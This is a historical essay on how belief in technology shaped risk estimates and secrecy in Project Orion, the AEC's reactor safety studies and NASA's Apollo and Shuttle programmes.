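The physicist Freeman Dyson took leave from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to join Project Orion. His slogan was "Saturn by 1970", and he hoped to travel on its spaceship himself. In a manifesto he wrote that the bombs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki "shall one day open the skies to man". The San Diego Reader's *The amazing San Diego atomic put put rocket* reports that Taylor felt partly guilty for Hiroshima and that the team hoped to atone for it. Dyson later told Retro Report that the sense of power was "intoxicating".

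The team nevertheless estimated how many people the fallout would kill. Dyson's figure was about one cancer death per mission, worldwide. *Project Orion* (Kantrowitz, 2002), a review of George Dyson's book, dates the estimate to 1959 and reports that Freeman Dyson thought the toll too high. *Reflections on Project Orion* (Bernstein, 2020) gives the figure as at least one death and also reports that it soured him on the project. Popular accounts give figures from a tenth of a death to ten. About three billion people were alive at the time, so one death per mission meant a risk of about one in three billion for each person. No individual would notice such a risk, but a programme of a hundred flights would be expected to kill a hundred people who had never agreed to it.

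Bernstein, who worked on Orion, asked whether the crew could launch with ordinary explosives and save the bombs for space. Dyson had already considered this and told him that the earth's magnetic field would still guide the bombs' charged debris back down.

Dyson's recollections differ somewhat from these accounts. In *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, part of a 1998 Web of Stories interview, he said that the team had considered the deaths acceptable because coal mining and traffic killed far more people, but that he came to doubt the public would agree. In *Project Orion*, another part of the interview, he said that the team had also compared Orion's fallout with that of a nuclear war and of the weapons tests then under way. A full mission would have added about 1 per cent to the fallout from a year of those tests, which makes Orion look harmless only to someone who already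 accepts the tests.

The team also counted on future improvements. "We assumed there would be cleaner bombs to make it acceptable," Dyson said in Times Higher Education's *'We'll make Saturn by '70'*. The designers hoped to cut the fallout a hundredfold but managed only tenfold. Alvin Weinberg similarly counted on future improvements in dealing with nuclear waste.

Dyson was less careful about accidents than about fallout. In *Death of a Project* (1965), he noted that officials imagined a shipload of atomic bombs going off together and destroying half of Florida. He said it was "technically easy to make such an accident impossible", although nobody had built the ship. The project was secret while it was running, so any openness was mostly among colleagues and the public could not judge either danger. The team did not get the basic technical facts declassified until October 1964, three months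 before the project ended.

Dyson finally decided to support a nuclear test ban because of a graph. While working at the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the summers of 1962 and 1963, he plotted the number of nuclear tests each year and found that it doubled about every three years. He reasoned that each test raised two new questions, which needed two more tests, so the growth would not stop without a treaty. He testified to the Senate in favour of the ban, knowing that it would end Orion. His new employer may also have influenced him, and he later joked that the agency existed to support the treaty. He still mourned Orion in 1965, when he wrote that it was the first major expansion of human technology that anyone had suppressed in modern times. But in 2010 he told Big Think that the spread of radioactivity was its "fatal flaw".

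### Weapons work, prestige and belief

Many people suspected that Plowshare was a way to keep testing weapons. The AEC placed it under its division of military application. According to the Alaska Conservation Society's bulletin, Livermore had begun looking at underground explosions in 1955 because public fear of fallout threatened its weapons tests. When the AEC showed a film about Chariot in Geneva in 1958, Soviet delegates denounced the project as disguised military research. The AEC also continued Chariot after giving up the plan for a harbour, which is easier to explain if Livermore mainly wanted data on craters. But someone who sincerely wanted to dig canals with bombs would have needed the same data.

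The dates of the tests count against the theory that Plowshare was only a cover for weapons testing. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground weapons tests, so Livermore no longer needed a peaceful pretext for them. Yet 21 of Plowshare's 27 tests came after the treaty, and many of them were aimed at commercial uses that weapons designers had no need to pursue. The laboratory could still have wanted the money and the work for its staff. Prestige mattered too, as the foreign guests at Gnome suggest, and the United States used the prospect of a nuclear-dug canal in its negotiations with Panama. These motives explain why the government paid for Plowshare, but they do less to explain Teller's replies to Rogers or why supporters persisted after the gas tests had lost money.

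Orion was funded in the shock that followed the first Soviet satellite, when, as Dyson put it, money was easy to get for "crazy projects". The shock wore off within about two years, but the team kept going. NASA turned Orion down, and in 1960 the Defense Department's research agency dropped it. Taylor then went to the Air Force, which by law could pay only for military projects. To satisfy it, the team sketched a fleet of bomb-driven warships in orbit, although Taylor and Dyson still wanted to go to Saturn. Soviet delegates had accused Plowshare of hiding weapons research behind a peaceful purpose. For five years, Orion's physicists did the opposite, using a military purpose to hide their plans for a peaceful ship that the Air Force had no use for.

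## Reactor safety at the US Atomic Energy Commission

While one part of the AEC was planning to blast a harbour in Alaska, another was deciding whether nuclear power stations were safe enough to build. Edward Teller worked on both problems, and he was much more careful about reactors than about harbours. In the late 1940s he led the agency's Reactor Safeguards Committee, a panel of independent experts. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the committee's rule for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

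distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

Under the committee's rule, a 250-megawatt reactor needed five miles of land on every side. A large modern plant, at about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need seventeen. The committee said it had to be this strict because it knew so little. Even Hanford, the huge Washington State site where the government made plutonium for bombs, did not have enough land, but its reactors kept running because the government wanted the plutonium.

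General Electric, which operated Hanford, tried to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster. According to Wellock, the committee had indicated in 1950 that it would stop worrying if someone could show that this chance was one in a million. In 1953 the company's head of statistics proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the chance of each, and combining them. The company gave up after eight months because its staff could not think of all the ways a reactor might fail, and few of them understood both statistics and reactors. One in a million had become the goal more than twenty years before anyone had a workable way to check it.

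### One agency with two duties

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC a dual mandate to promote the technology and regulate its safety. The agency also continued to make nuclear weapons. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, traces the law less to a shortage of electricity than to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Hope for the technology also played a part. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the AEC's five commissioners, warned that this "great benefit to mankind" might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

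The two duties conflicted in 1956. A group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied for a permit to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The safety committee reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. Before the commissioners voted, their chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the committee's report, and offered it to Congress only in confidence. The commissioners then voted three to one to grant the permit. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the agency would not ordinarily do this, but argued that waiting for assurance "might delay a very important program".

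Vance was weighing safety against delay, much as theory predicts a believer would. He also expected the company to settle the open questions before it could get an operating licence. Congress was angry, and in 1957 it required the AEC to publish the committee's reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications.

For practical reasons, Congress left the AEC to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congressional staff doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit qualified people, and the AEC's lawyers argued that regulators needed daily contact with the scientists who developed reactors. In 1956 few people outside the programme knew enough to check it. In Walker's judgement, the agency considered promotion more immediate than safety, but not more important.

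### Asking the experts in 1957

In 1957 Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which would offer reactor owners $500 million of government insurance on top of the $60 million that private insurers would sell them. A General Electric manager had told Congress that the company would stop work on a power station in Illinois unless the law passed. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island answered in the AEC report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, which soon became known by its document number, WASH-740.

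The Brookhaven team imagined a reactor about thirty miles from a large city, assumed that half of its radioactive fission products escaped, and calculated where the wind and rain would carry them. In the worst case, the accident would have killed 3,400 people, injured 43,000 and caused $7 billion in damage. The team could roughly estimate the consequences of a given release this way, but not its likelihood.

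The team asked specialists to estimate the probability of a major release. Some refused because they thought any number would imply that the probability was knowable. The others put it between one in 100,000 and one in a billion a year for each reactor. The AEC called the probability "exceedingly low", about one in a million, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" exactly how low.

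WASH-740 also compared the risk from reactors with the risk from cars. Its most pessimistic estimate of the chance of a major accident was one in 100,000 per reactor per year. With a hundred reactors, that meant one major accident every thousand years on average. If each accident killed 3,000 people, the average toll would be three deaths a year, or an annual risk of about one in fifty million for each American. The annual risk of dying in a car accident was about one in 5,000. The arithmetic was right, but it averaged the danger over the whole country, when the deaths would come all at once among people living downwind.

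The poll recorded experts' opinions. The highest estimate was 10,000 times the lowest, and none covered kinds of accident that nobody had yet imagined. The experts had also chosen to work on reactors, so they may already have been more hopeful about them than most people.

### The update that the AEC did not publish

WASH-740 became popular with opponents of nuclear power. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for a new version, expecting better safety equipment to make the results less severe. The AEC's head of reactor research had already warned that larger reactors might make the results worse. Walker (1992) bases his account in *Containing the Atom* on the agency's own files, to which he had full access. He was the official historian of the AEC's successor but was free to draw his own conclusions.

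The Brookhaven team again assumed a worst case, in which the core of a 1,000-megawatt plant melted, the safety systems failed, and a large hole opened in the containment, the strong building around the reactor. The team estimated that up to 45,000 people might die, thirteen times the 1957 estimate, and that the contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania. It refused to estimate how likely such an accident was, or to count on safety equipment that might not work.

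AEC officials disliked the result. Stanley Szawlewicz, who worked in the division that developed civilian reactors, wanted to study "reasonable accidents" instead. William Cottrell, who coordinated nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, objected on technical grounds that his laboratory's experiments suggested a smaller release. He also wrote in a private letter that the study would be "quite detrimental to the exploitation of the potential benefits of nuclear science", treating the promised benefits as a reason to worry about publishing a hazard estimate. David Okrent, a member of the safety committee, complained that his colleagues secretly hoped someone else would supply optimistic probabilities.

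Clifford Beck, the AEC's senior technical regulator, looked for estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. The Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, examined the combined operating record of American reactors, about 1,500 years. It concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 a year for each reactor. The usual rule for a record without a catastrophe, 3 divided by the years of operation, gives the same figure. This was an upper limit set by the short record, and the contractor believed that the true chance was smaller. Still, the record could not rule out two catastrophes a year among 1,000 reactors. To support a chance of one in a million in this way, those 1,000 reactors would have to run for 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

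A second estimate combined expert judgement, data on failed parts and diagrams of reactor systems. It put the chance of an accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶) per reactor per year. At the lowest figure, a reactor would average one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The regulatory staff judged the estimates useless. The method could count only the failures that the analysts had listed, and it multiplied their guesses together.

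The AEC faced a dilemma, since a frightening report would help opponents but a reassuring one would suggest that the industry no longer needed government insurance. Beck sent drafts to the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, whose safety committee asked the AEC not to publish the results. In June 1965 AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter with no numbers, after showing a draft to Chet Holifield, a leading committee member. Seaborg described major accidents as "still more remote" than before but wrote that their consequences could be greater. Congress extended the insurance law for ten years.

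Commissioner James Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. When a campaigner against a Californian reactor asked for a copy, Commissioner John Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". The AEC also informally agreed with coal companies that they would keep quiet about reactor safety if the agency kept quiet about air pollution from coal.

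Walker thinks the AEC had sound reasons to fear that opponents would misuse the figures. The worst case assumed that every safeguard failed, which would have been hard to explain to the public. He adds that withholding the study deprived scientists of no vital new insight. But he calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised", because many people knew about the study and the agency had shown industry what it hid from the public. Fear of misuse can explain why the AEC did not want to publish the report, but not why Palfrey denied that it existed.

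### Containment, cooling and shutdown

Until 1966 the AEC expected the containment building to hold in any reactor accident. Reviewers of two large new reactors, in Illinois and New York, then realised that a melting core might burn through the reactor vessel and the floor of the building. They called this the China syndrome, after a joke that the molten fuel would end up in China. Regulators now had to argue that a meltdown was very unlikely, because they could no longer promise that radioactivity would stay inside. Alvin Weinberg wrote that reactor safety had become "probabilistic".

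General Electric proposed to make the emergency cooling system, which floods an overheating core with water, so reliable that the AEC could relax its requirements for containment. A company executive mocked the agency's "almost mystical belief" in containment. Beck rejected the proposal because he wanted lines of defence that worked in different ways, so that one mistake could not defeat them all. His decision suggests that the AEC did not simply do what industry wanted.

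The AEC's 1965 draft design rules required containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The agency also shifted its research from molten cores to cooling systems, and the Atomic Industrial Forum argued that there was no need to study extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

The industry was equally confident about emergency shutdown. General Electric put the chance of a failed shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that can only have come from calculation. Five independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 tries would all fail together once in 1,000 trillion tries, so a company that assumes independence can reach almost any figure by counting more safeguards. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the safety committee, allowed for faults that could disable several safeguards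 at once, as a manufacturing defect had done to the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. He thought shutdown would fail about once in every 1,000 times it was needed. Since most reactors have a disturbance that requires shutdown about once a year, 1,000 reactors would have about one such failure every year.

All four American reactor manufacturers argued that this accident was not credible. The AEC's staff disagreed and set an informal target probability of one in ten million a year for any single type of accident, though confirming that a reactor met it would take generations of experience. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who had called General Electric's probabilities fake, remained influential, and in 1972 he recruited the scientist who would lead the agency's next attempt to calculate the risk.

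### The cooling hearings

Once the AEC relied on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown, it needed evidence that the cooling worked. Small tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971 suggested that it might not. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, describe how researchers heated an artificial core, let its water escape through a break and then pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the new water ran out through the same break. The test core was nine inches long and a real one is twelve feet long, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail.

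The AEC had been planning a larger test reactor since the early 1960s, but it had moved money from it to the fast breeder, which Seaborg considered "a priority national goal". The agency now tried to keep the Idaho results from the public, and even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued temporary rules that capped the heat a reactor could produce, and some plants would have to cut their output to comply. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, attacked the rules as vague. Some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's doubts.

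The agency then held public hearings, hoping to settle the matter for all reactors at once rather than plant by plant. The hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over eighteen months, filling more than 22,000 pages. Opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it. The safety committee chose not to testify in person. In a letter to the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, the committee's chairman explained that it gave public advice only through written reports that represented a consensus (Siess (1972), in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*). That is a reasonable rule for an advisory body, but it meant that members with individual doubts would not voice them at the hearing. The final rules made small but important changes to the temporary ones.

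Dissent sometimes influenced the AEC even when the agency rejected it. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the agency's Livermore laboratory, argued that the permitted level of radiation could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. The AEC replied that the whole population could not receive that much, because the limit applied to someone standing at a plant's boundary all year. Most radiation specialists agreed with the agency. In June 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed guidelines that would cut permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public and undercut its critics.

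### How Weinberg lost his post

Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, was the most senior dissenter to leave. He gave his reasons in his 1994 autobiography, *The First Nuclear Era*, and Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg's autobiography* (2022) reproduces those passages at length. The site promotes the kind of reactor Weinberg favoured, so its selection is not neutral.

Weinberg wanted to build a breeder that used molten salt and thorium. The main goal of the AEC's reactor programme was already a different breeder, cooled by liquid metal, and Milton Shaw, who ran the reactor division, pursued it aggressively. Weinberg recalled that Oak Ridge was also "being troublesome over the question of reactor safety". Eventually an exasperated Holifield told him that if he was concerned about the safety of reactors, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy", which left Weinberg speechless.

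In *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory interview for his eightieth birthday, Weinberg put more weight on quarrels that were not about safety. He recalled that Shaw was single-minded about his breeder reactor, and that Holifield "blew his stack" on hearing that Weinberg was working with two senators to make Oak Ridge a national environmental laboratory. Weinberg said that they were "out to get me fired, which happened", but also that he had left at an appropriate time after 26 years as director. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that safety was one of several reasons for his removal.

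Both sides of this quarrel believed in nuclear power, so that belief does not explain it well. Weinberg wrote that he became "obsessed" with the idea that humanity's whole future depended on the breeder. His opponents wanted a breeder as much as he did, and they controlled the budget. They were angry that he publicly doubted the reactors they had chosen. Weinberg's enthusiasm and dissent went together, since he thought the molten-salt design was both safer and more promising.

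### Splitting the agency

By 1971 the AEC was struggling to regulate. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent. A federal court then ruled that the agency had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law. In October 1971 Schlesinger told industry leaders not to expect the AEC to fight their political battles, and said its role was to be a referee for the public.

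Critics said the AEC could not be trusted to regulate an industry it was also charged with promoting. After the 1973 oil crisis, the industry's supporters wanted change too, and President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency in the hope of faster licensing. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC, giving safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and energy research to a separate administration.

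### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC's last attempt to calculate the risk began when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the 1965 update, which the agency had hidden. The agency refused to release it but promised a new study. In 1972 Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. Nearly sixty people worked on it.

Their main tool was the fault tree, which Bell Labs had devised in 1962 for a missile programme. An analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards through everything that could cause it. When several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent, and when any one is enough, the analyst adds them.

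A domestic water heater shows how this works. Suppose it bursts if the thermostat sticks (one chance in 100 a year) while the relief valve is jammed (one in 200), which gives a probability of one in 20,000. Suppose corrosion can also burst the tank, with a probability of one in 50,000. The total is about one in 14,000. A valve ten times as reliable would reduce the total to one in 40,000, but further improvements to the valve would hardly help, because corrosion would cause most of the remaining risk. A tree like this can therefore show which fault to fix first even if the total is uncertain, though it doesn't account for faults that the analyst left out.

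Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the chance of an accident in a system of thousands of parts from the parts' failure rates and the ways those failures combine. Hanauer wondered whether the AEC dared to try the method before it really knew how. The general manager hoped Rasmussen's study would bury WASH-740, and Commissioner Ramey said he was against the study if it showed the loss of even one life. Ramey agreed to let it go ahead in May 1973, after Rasmussen presented a rough estimate that the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects was one in a million. By then a threatened lawsuit had convinced the agency that it would have to release the 1965 update of WASH-740.

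The team's detailed analysis, drafted in August 1974, put the overall chance of an accident at one in 17,000 a year for each reactor, nearly sixty times the expected figure. The main causes were small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems, rather than the burst pipe that regulators had worried about most. The study also found that most such accidents would harm far fewer people than WASH-740 had suggested.

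The NRC published the final version in October 1975. According to its executive summary, other kinds of disaster were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people, counting only deaths soon after an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club had already criticized the draft, which they thought seriously underestimated the hazards (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*). In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. Failure rates that treat each piece of equipment as independent are misleading when a single fault like this can affect many at once.

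In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but sharply criticized much of how the team had applied it. The committee found that the team had underestimated its uncertainties, treated fires, earthquakes and human error inadequately, and studied only two reactors. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the committee's complaints about "indefensible" calculations and a summary with "soothing tones". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

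The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and operators who misread the instruments sharply reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified both small leaks and operator error as major risks, and the accident restored the study's reputation.

Three Mile Island also supported Beck's refusal to give up strong containment. The emergency cooling worked as designed until the operators turned it down, but the containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. If the AEC had traded strong containment for more reliable cooling equipment, it would have strengthened the defence that the operators turned almost off. The accident also supported General Electric's argument in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps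 that could grow into serious accidents.

### Why the estimates differed

The figures are easier to compare as the average time between accidents if the country had 1,000 reactors, although they are based on somewhat different definitions of an accident.

| Estimate | Chance a year for each reactor | Average gap with 1,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Planning Research, 1965 (a ceiling) | 1 in 500 | 6 months |
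| Reactor Safety Study, 1974 | 1 in 17,000 | 17 years |
| Experts polled for WASH-740, 1957 | about 1 in a million | 1,000 years |
| Second estimate of 1965 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion | 100,000 years to 10 trillion years |

The estimates varied this widely mostly because nobody in 1965 had the operating record or the method to tell one in 500 from one in a million. The regulators knew this, so they threw out the most optimistic estimate they had. But some of the ignorance was avoidable. The AEC spent money on the breeder reactor that could have paid for cooling tests, and the industry opposed research on extreme accidents. In a summary printed in Physics Today in 1975, outside reviewers still called for a greatly expanded research programme.

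General Electric and experts with no reactor to sell had the same shortage of data, but the experts' estimates of the chance of shutdown failure were billions of times higher. Commercial interest is the simplest explanation for that gap, and it also helps to explain why the 1965 update stayed secret. Financial decisions were a better guide than the estimates to how confident people were. Manufacturers wanted government insurance before they would build reactors, and when Congress pressed private insurers in 1965 to raise their cover from $60 million to $100 million, the insurers offered only $14 million more.

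Sincere confidence in technology best explains why the one-in-a-million figure lasted so long. If officials had known it was wrong, they would probably not have paid for a large study that could expose it, and when the study produced a worse figure, they published it. Weinberg later admitted that in the early days he and his colleagues "almost never compared" the built-in safety of different reactors, because they used to say that engineering would make every reactor safe.

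It is harder to show that the promise of a better world lowered anyone's estimate of risk. Seaborg believed in that promise. In 1971 he and a co-author wrote that nuclear power would soon be so cheap that poor countries would have abundant food, water and clean air. But the regulators' low figures could equally have come from ordinary professional pride. The influence of the promise is easier to see in the agency's priorities and secrecy. Libby, Vance and Cottrell all cited the benefits of nuclear power as a reason to limit regulation, avoid delay or worry about publishing a hazard. The AEC also needed a healthy industry to justify its own programmes, so even there belief and self-interest favoured the same decisions.

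## Spaceflight, from the rocket societies to the Shuttle inquiries

Spaceflight enthusiasts had taken military money before Orion's physicists did. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge argued in his 1975 doctoral dissertation that spaceflight began that way, and he returned to the argument in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (Bainbridge, 2002). In his account, visionaries such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in America and Hermann Oberth in Germany worked out the idea, and small volunteer societies formed around their writings. Then a few "shrewd and dynamic entrepreneurs", above all Wernher von Braun in Germany and Sergei Korolev in the Soviet Union, took the movement on a "military detour" and won their governments' support. The movement eventually became part of the state space programmes.

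Bainbridge doubts that ordinary motives could ever take people to other planets. The Earth has plenty of almost every useful chemical element, so bringing raw materials back from Mars would make no sense, and the countries rich enough to colonise space mostly have birth rates too low to need the room. If he is right, people who want to settle the solar system have some other reason, and spaceflight is a good place to look for the effects of belief.

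### The military detour

According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, none of the rocket societies had more than 700 members between the wars, and the German one ran so short of money in 1929 that it stopped printing its magazine. In 1932 army officers visited its test ground and offered it a contract, even though the rocket they watched failed. Von Braun, a member who had dreamed since childhood of going into space and taking humanity with him, was working for the army by 1933.

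His team built the V-2, the first ballistic missile. Between September 1944 and February 1945, prisoners in the Mittelwerk tunnels near Nordhausen assembled 600 to 700 of them a month. The German army fired more than a thousand in that time at Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Allied troops in Germany, killing 2,754 people and injuring 6,523.

Von Braun later said that he and his colleagues had felt "a genuine regret" that a missile born of idealism had been used to kill, and that they had designed it to open the way to other planets. Both statements concern the people the rocket hit, and neither mentions the prisoners who built it. He made both statements after the war, when he had a new country to win over. His membership of a penniless rocket club is better evidence that he believed in spaceflight, because he joined before there was anything to gain from it.

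Belief in spaceflight can't have distorted the V-2 team's hazard assessment, since the rocket was built to do harm. If belief mattered, it did so by making the harm seem justified, and the people harmed had never heard of the dream of spaceflight. But belief may not have mattered. Von Braun worked under a dictatorship that had made his research secret, and an engineer with no interest in Mars might have done the same work for the same employer.

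Historians have raised that point against Bainbridge. Michael Neufeld gave more weight to the technical needs of the German war machine, and Walter McDougall to the technocratic values of the Soviet state. Bainbridge replied that they were describing later stages and that the movement was crucial at the very beginning, though he granted that how long its influence lasted is open to debate.

Members of the British Interplanetary Society had the same vision, and in 1947 one of its leaders, the engineer Arthur "Val" Cleaver, urged them to resist military uses of space technology at every opportunity. But an explosives law of 1875 barred private tests of liquid-fuel rockets in Britain, and no army approached the society, so it wrote papers and drew up design studies. The comparison supports the historians' account of why the rockets got built, although Bainbridge can still explain why trained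 enthusiasts were waiting when the German officers arrived.

### The Apollo study that NASA threw away

After the war, von Braun's team eventually joined NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, where it worked on the rockets for the Moon landings. Its members were perhaps the most committed believers in the American programme, and they were careful engineers. Other NASA centres adopted systems engineering, a discipline of formal reviews and communication between teams. Together with related practices, it cut the failure rate of robotic spacecraft from about 50 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent. Von Braun's team did not use it but still achieved very high reliability, according to NASA's ASK Magazine (2013).

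NASA also wanted to know Apollo's odds of success. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, records that the agency's administrator, James Webb, and his head of manned spaceflight hired General Electric to study the reliability of the complete Apollo vehicle. In the best-known story about Apollo's risk, a calculation put the chance of landing men on the Moon and bringing them back at "less than 5 percent", the administrator feared that in public "the numbers could do irreparable harm", and NASA stopped making numerical risk estimates.

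Both the percentage and the quotation go back to *The Space Shuttle*, a 1989 article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Bell and Esch worked from interviews and gave no references. Later writers have relied heavily on their article, especially Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, who based his theory of the Shuttle accidents on the story.

Other sources support part of this story. Three years before the article appeared, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional hearing that the Apollo estimates had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study" (Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*). He gave no percentage, and his stated reason was that the numbers were wrong, not that they were embarrassing. Boyer (2018), a presentation on risk analysis from NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, likewise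 says the agency abandoned the method because it believed the estimate was too high. A 2002 NASA guide to risk analysis introduces the story with "Legend has it". So NASA did drop a study because its results were pessimistic, but only the article reports the figure of 5 per cent and the administrator's fear of publicity.

The motive matters, because discarding a number one thinks is wrong may be sound judgement rather than concealment. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, think that the number was wrong. Analysts who were unsure how often a subsystem would fail entered a deliberately pessimistic rate for each one, and the pessimism compounded when the rates were combined. If a mission needs 100 things to go right, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts, the mission will succeed about 90 per cent of the time. If a cautious analyst puts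 each failure rate at 3 in 100, the estimated chance of success drops to just under 5 per cent.

The flights support this reading. Seven crews set out to land on the Moon, six landed, and all seven came home. If each had only a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, prefers another explanation. He quotes an early calculation by Apollo's planners that 30 astronauts would die before three returned, a success rate of about one in eleven, and argues that the fear this caused made people work so hard that they beat the odds. Both explanations may hold, since the engineers kept improving the machine after its risk was estimated.

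Either way, NASA drew a broad conclusion from a poor calculation. The head of reliability and safety on Apollo decided that "statistics don't count for anything" and that attention to design was what reduced risk. The agency came to rely on working out what would happen if each part of a system failed, and listing the parts whose failure would destroy the vehicle. This method finds weak points but doesn't estimate how likely each one is to fail, and it has trouble with combinations of failures, which fault trees handle well.

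### One in 100,000

NASA returned to numerical risk estimates because of the Galileo probe, which carried plutonium for power. NASA planned to launch it from the Shuttle, and the White House needed to know the chance of an accident that might scatter the plutonium. Jones, again following Bell and Esch, recounts that a contractor studied the record of solid-fuel boosters and found a failure rate of about 1 in 40. The study's NASA sponsor made an "engineering judgment" and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers complained that this had "no quantitative justification at all" and thought the boosters' record suggested about 1 in 100. Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and used 1 in 100,000.

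Testimony to Congress after the Challenger accident confirms the outline of this account. An interagency panel on nuclear safety in space, with members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, had studied the risk of booster failure repeatedly since at least 1983 and had objected several times to NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000. The panel's estimate of 1 in 1,000 drew on 1,903 earlier launches of solid rockets, and one of its chairmen testified that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" as far as NASA's figure. Silveira answered that the figure was a "design objective" and that NASA had built the boosters to that level, which means NASA was using a target as an estimate.

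The panel worked as a partial outside check because it asked an awkward question and didn't accept the answer. But it dealt only with missions carrying radioactive material, and it was concerned with the people on the ground. Challenger's last flight carried no plutonium, so the panel had no say in it. The panel's three chairmen declined to elaborate on their testimony, saying the White House had told them not to speak without permission.

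The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, found the same disagreement inside NASA. He wrote in an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. He thought the failure rate might be about 1 in 50 for mature designs and below 1 in 100 with special care, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

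The Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, a rate of about 1 in 68. Each of the competing figures, taken as the chance of losing any one flight, would have led people to expect something quite different:

| Chance of losing a flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of losing two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1 in 11,000 |
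| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | about 1 in 120 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39 per cent |
| 1 in 40 | 3.4 | 85 per cent |

The engineers' risk estimates fit the Shuttle's record well. The contractor's estimate of 1 in 40 was a failure rate per booster, and it implied about one failure in the first 50 booster firings, which is what happened. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so over all 135 flights the same rate implied nearly seven failures. The actual total of one makes the estimate look too pessimistic, but NASA redesigned the boosters after that failure.

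The early Shuttle flights may have been more dangerous than anyone thought at the time. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA analysis, reassessed the whole programme using 30 years' experience. According to the space history site collectSPACE, it put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. On those figures, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 flights without a disaster. It did complete them, and its managers, like the people in the near-miss experiments, took the luck as a sign of safety.

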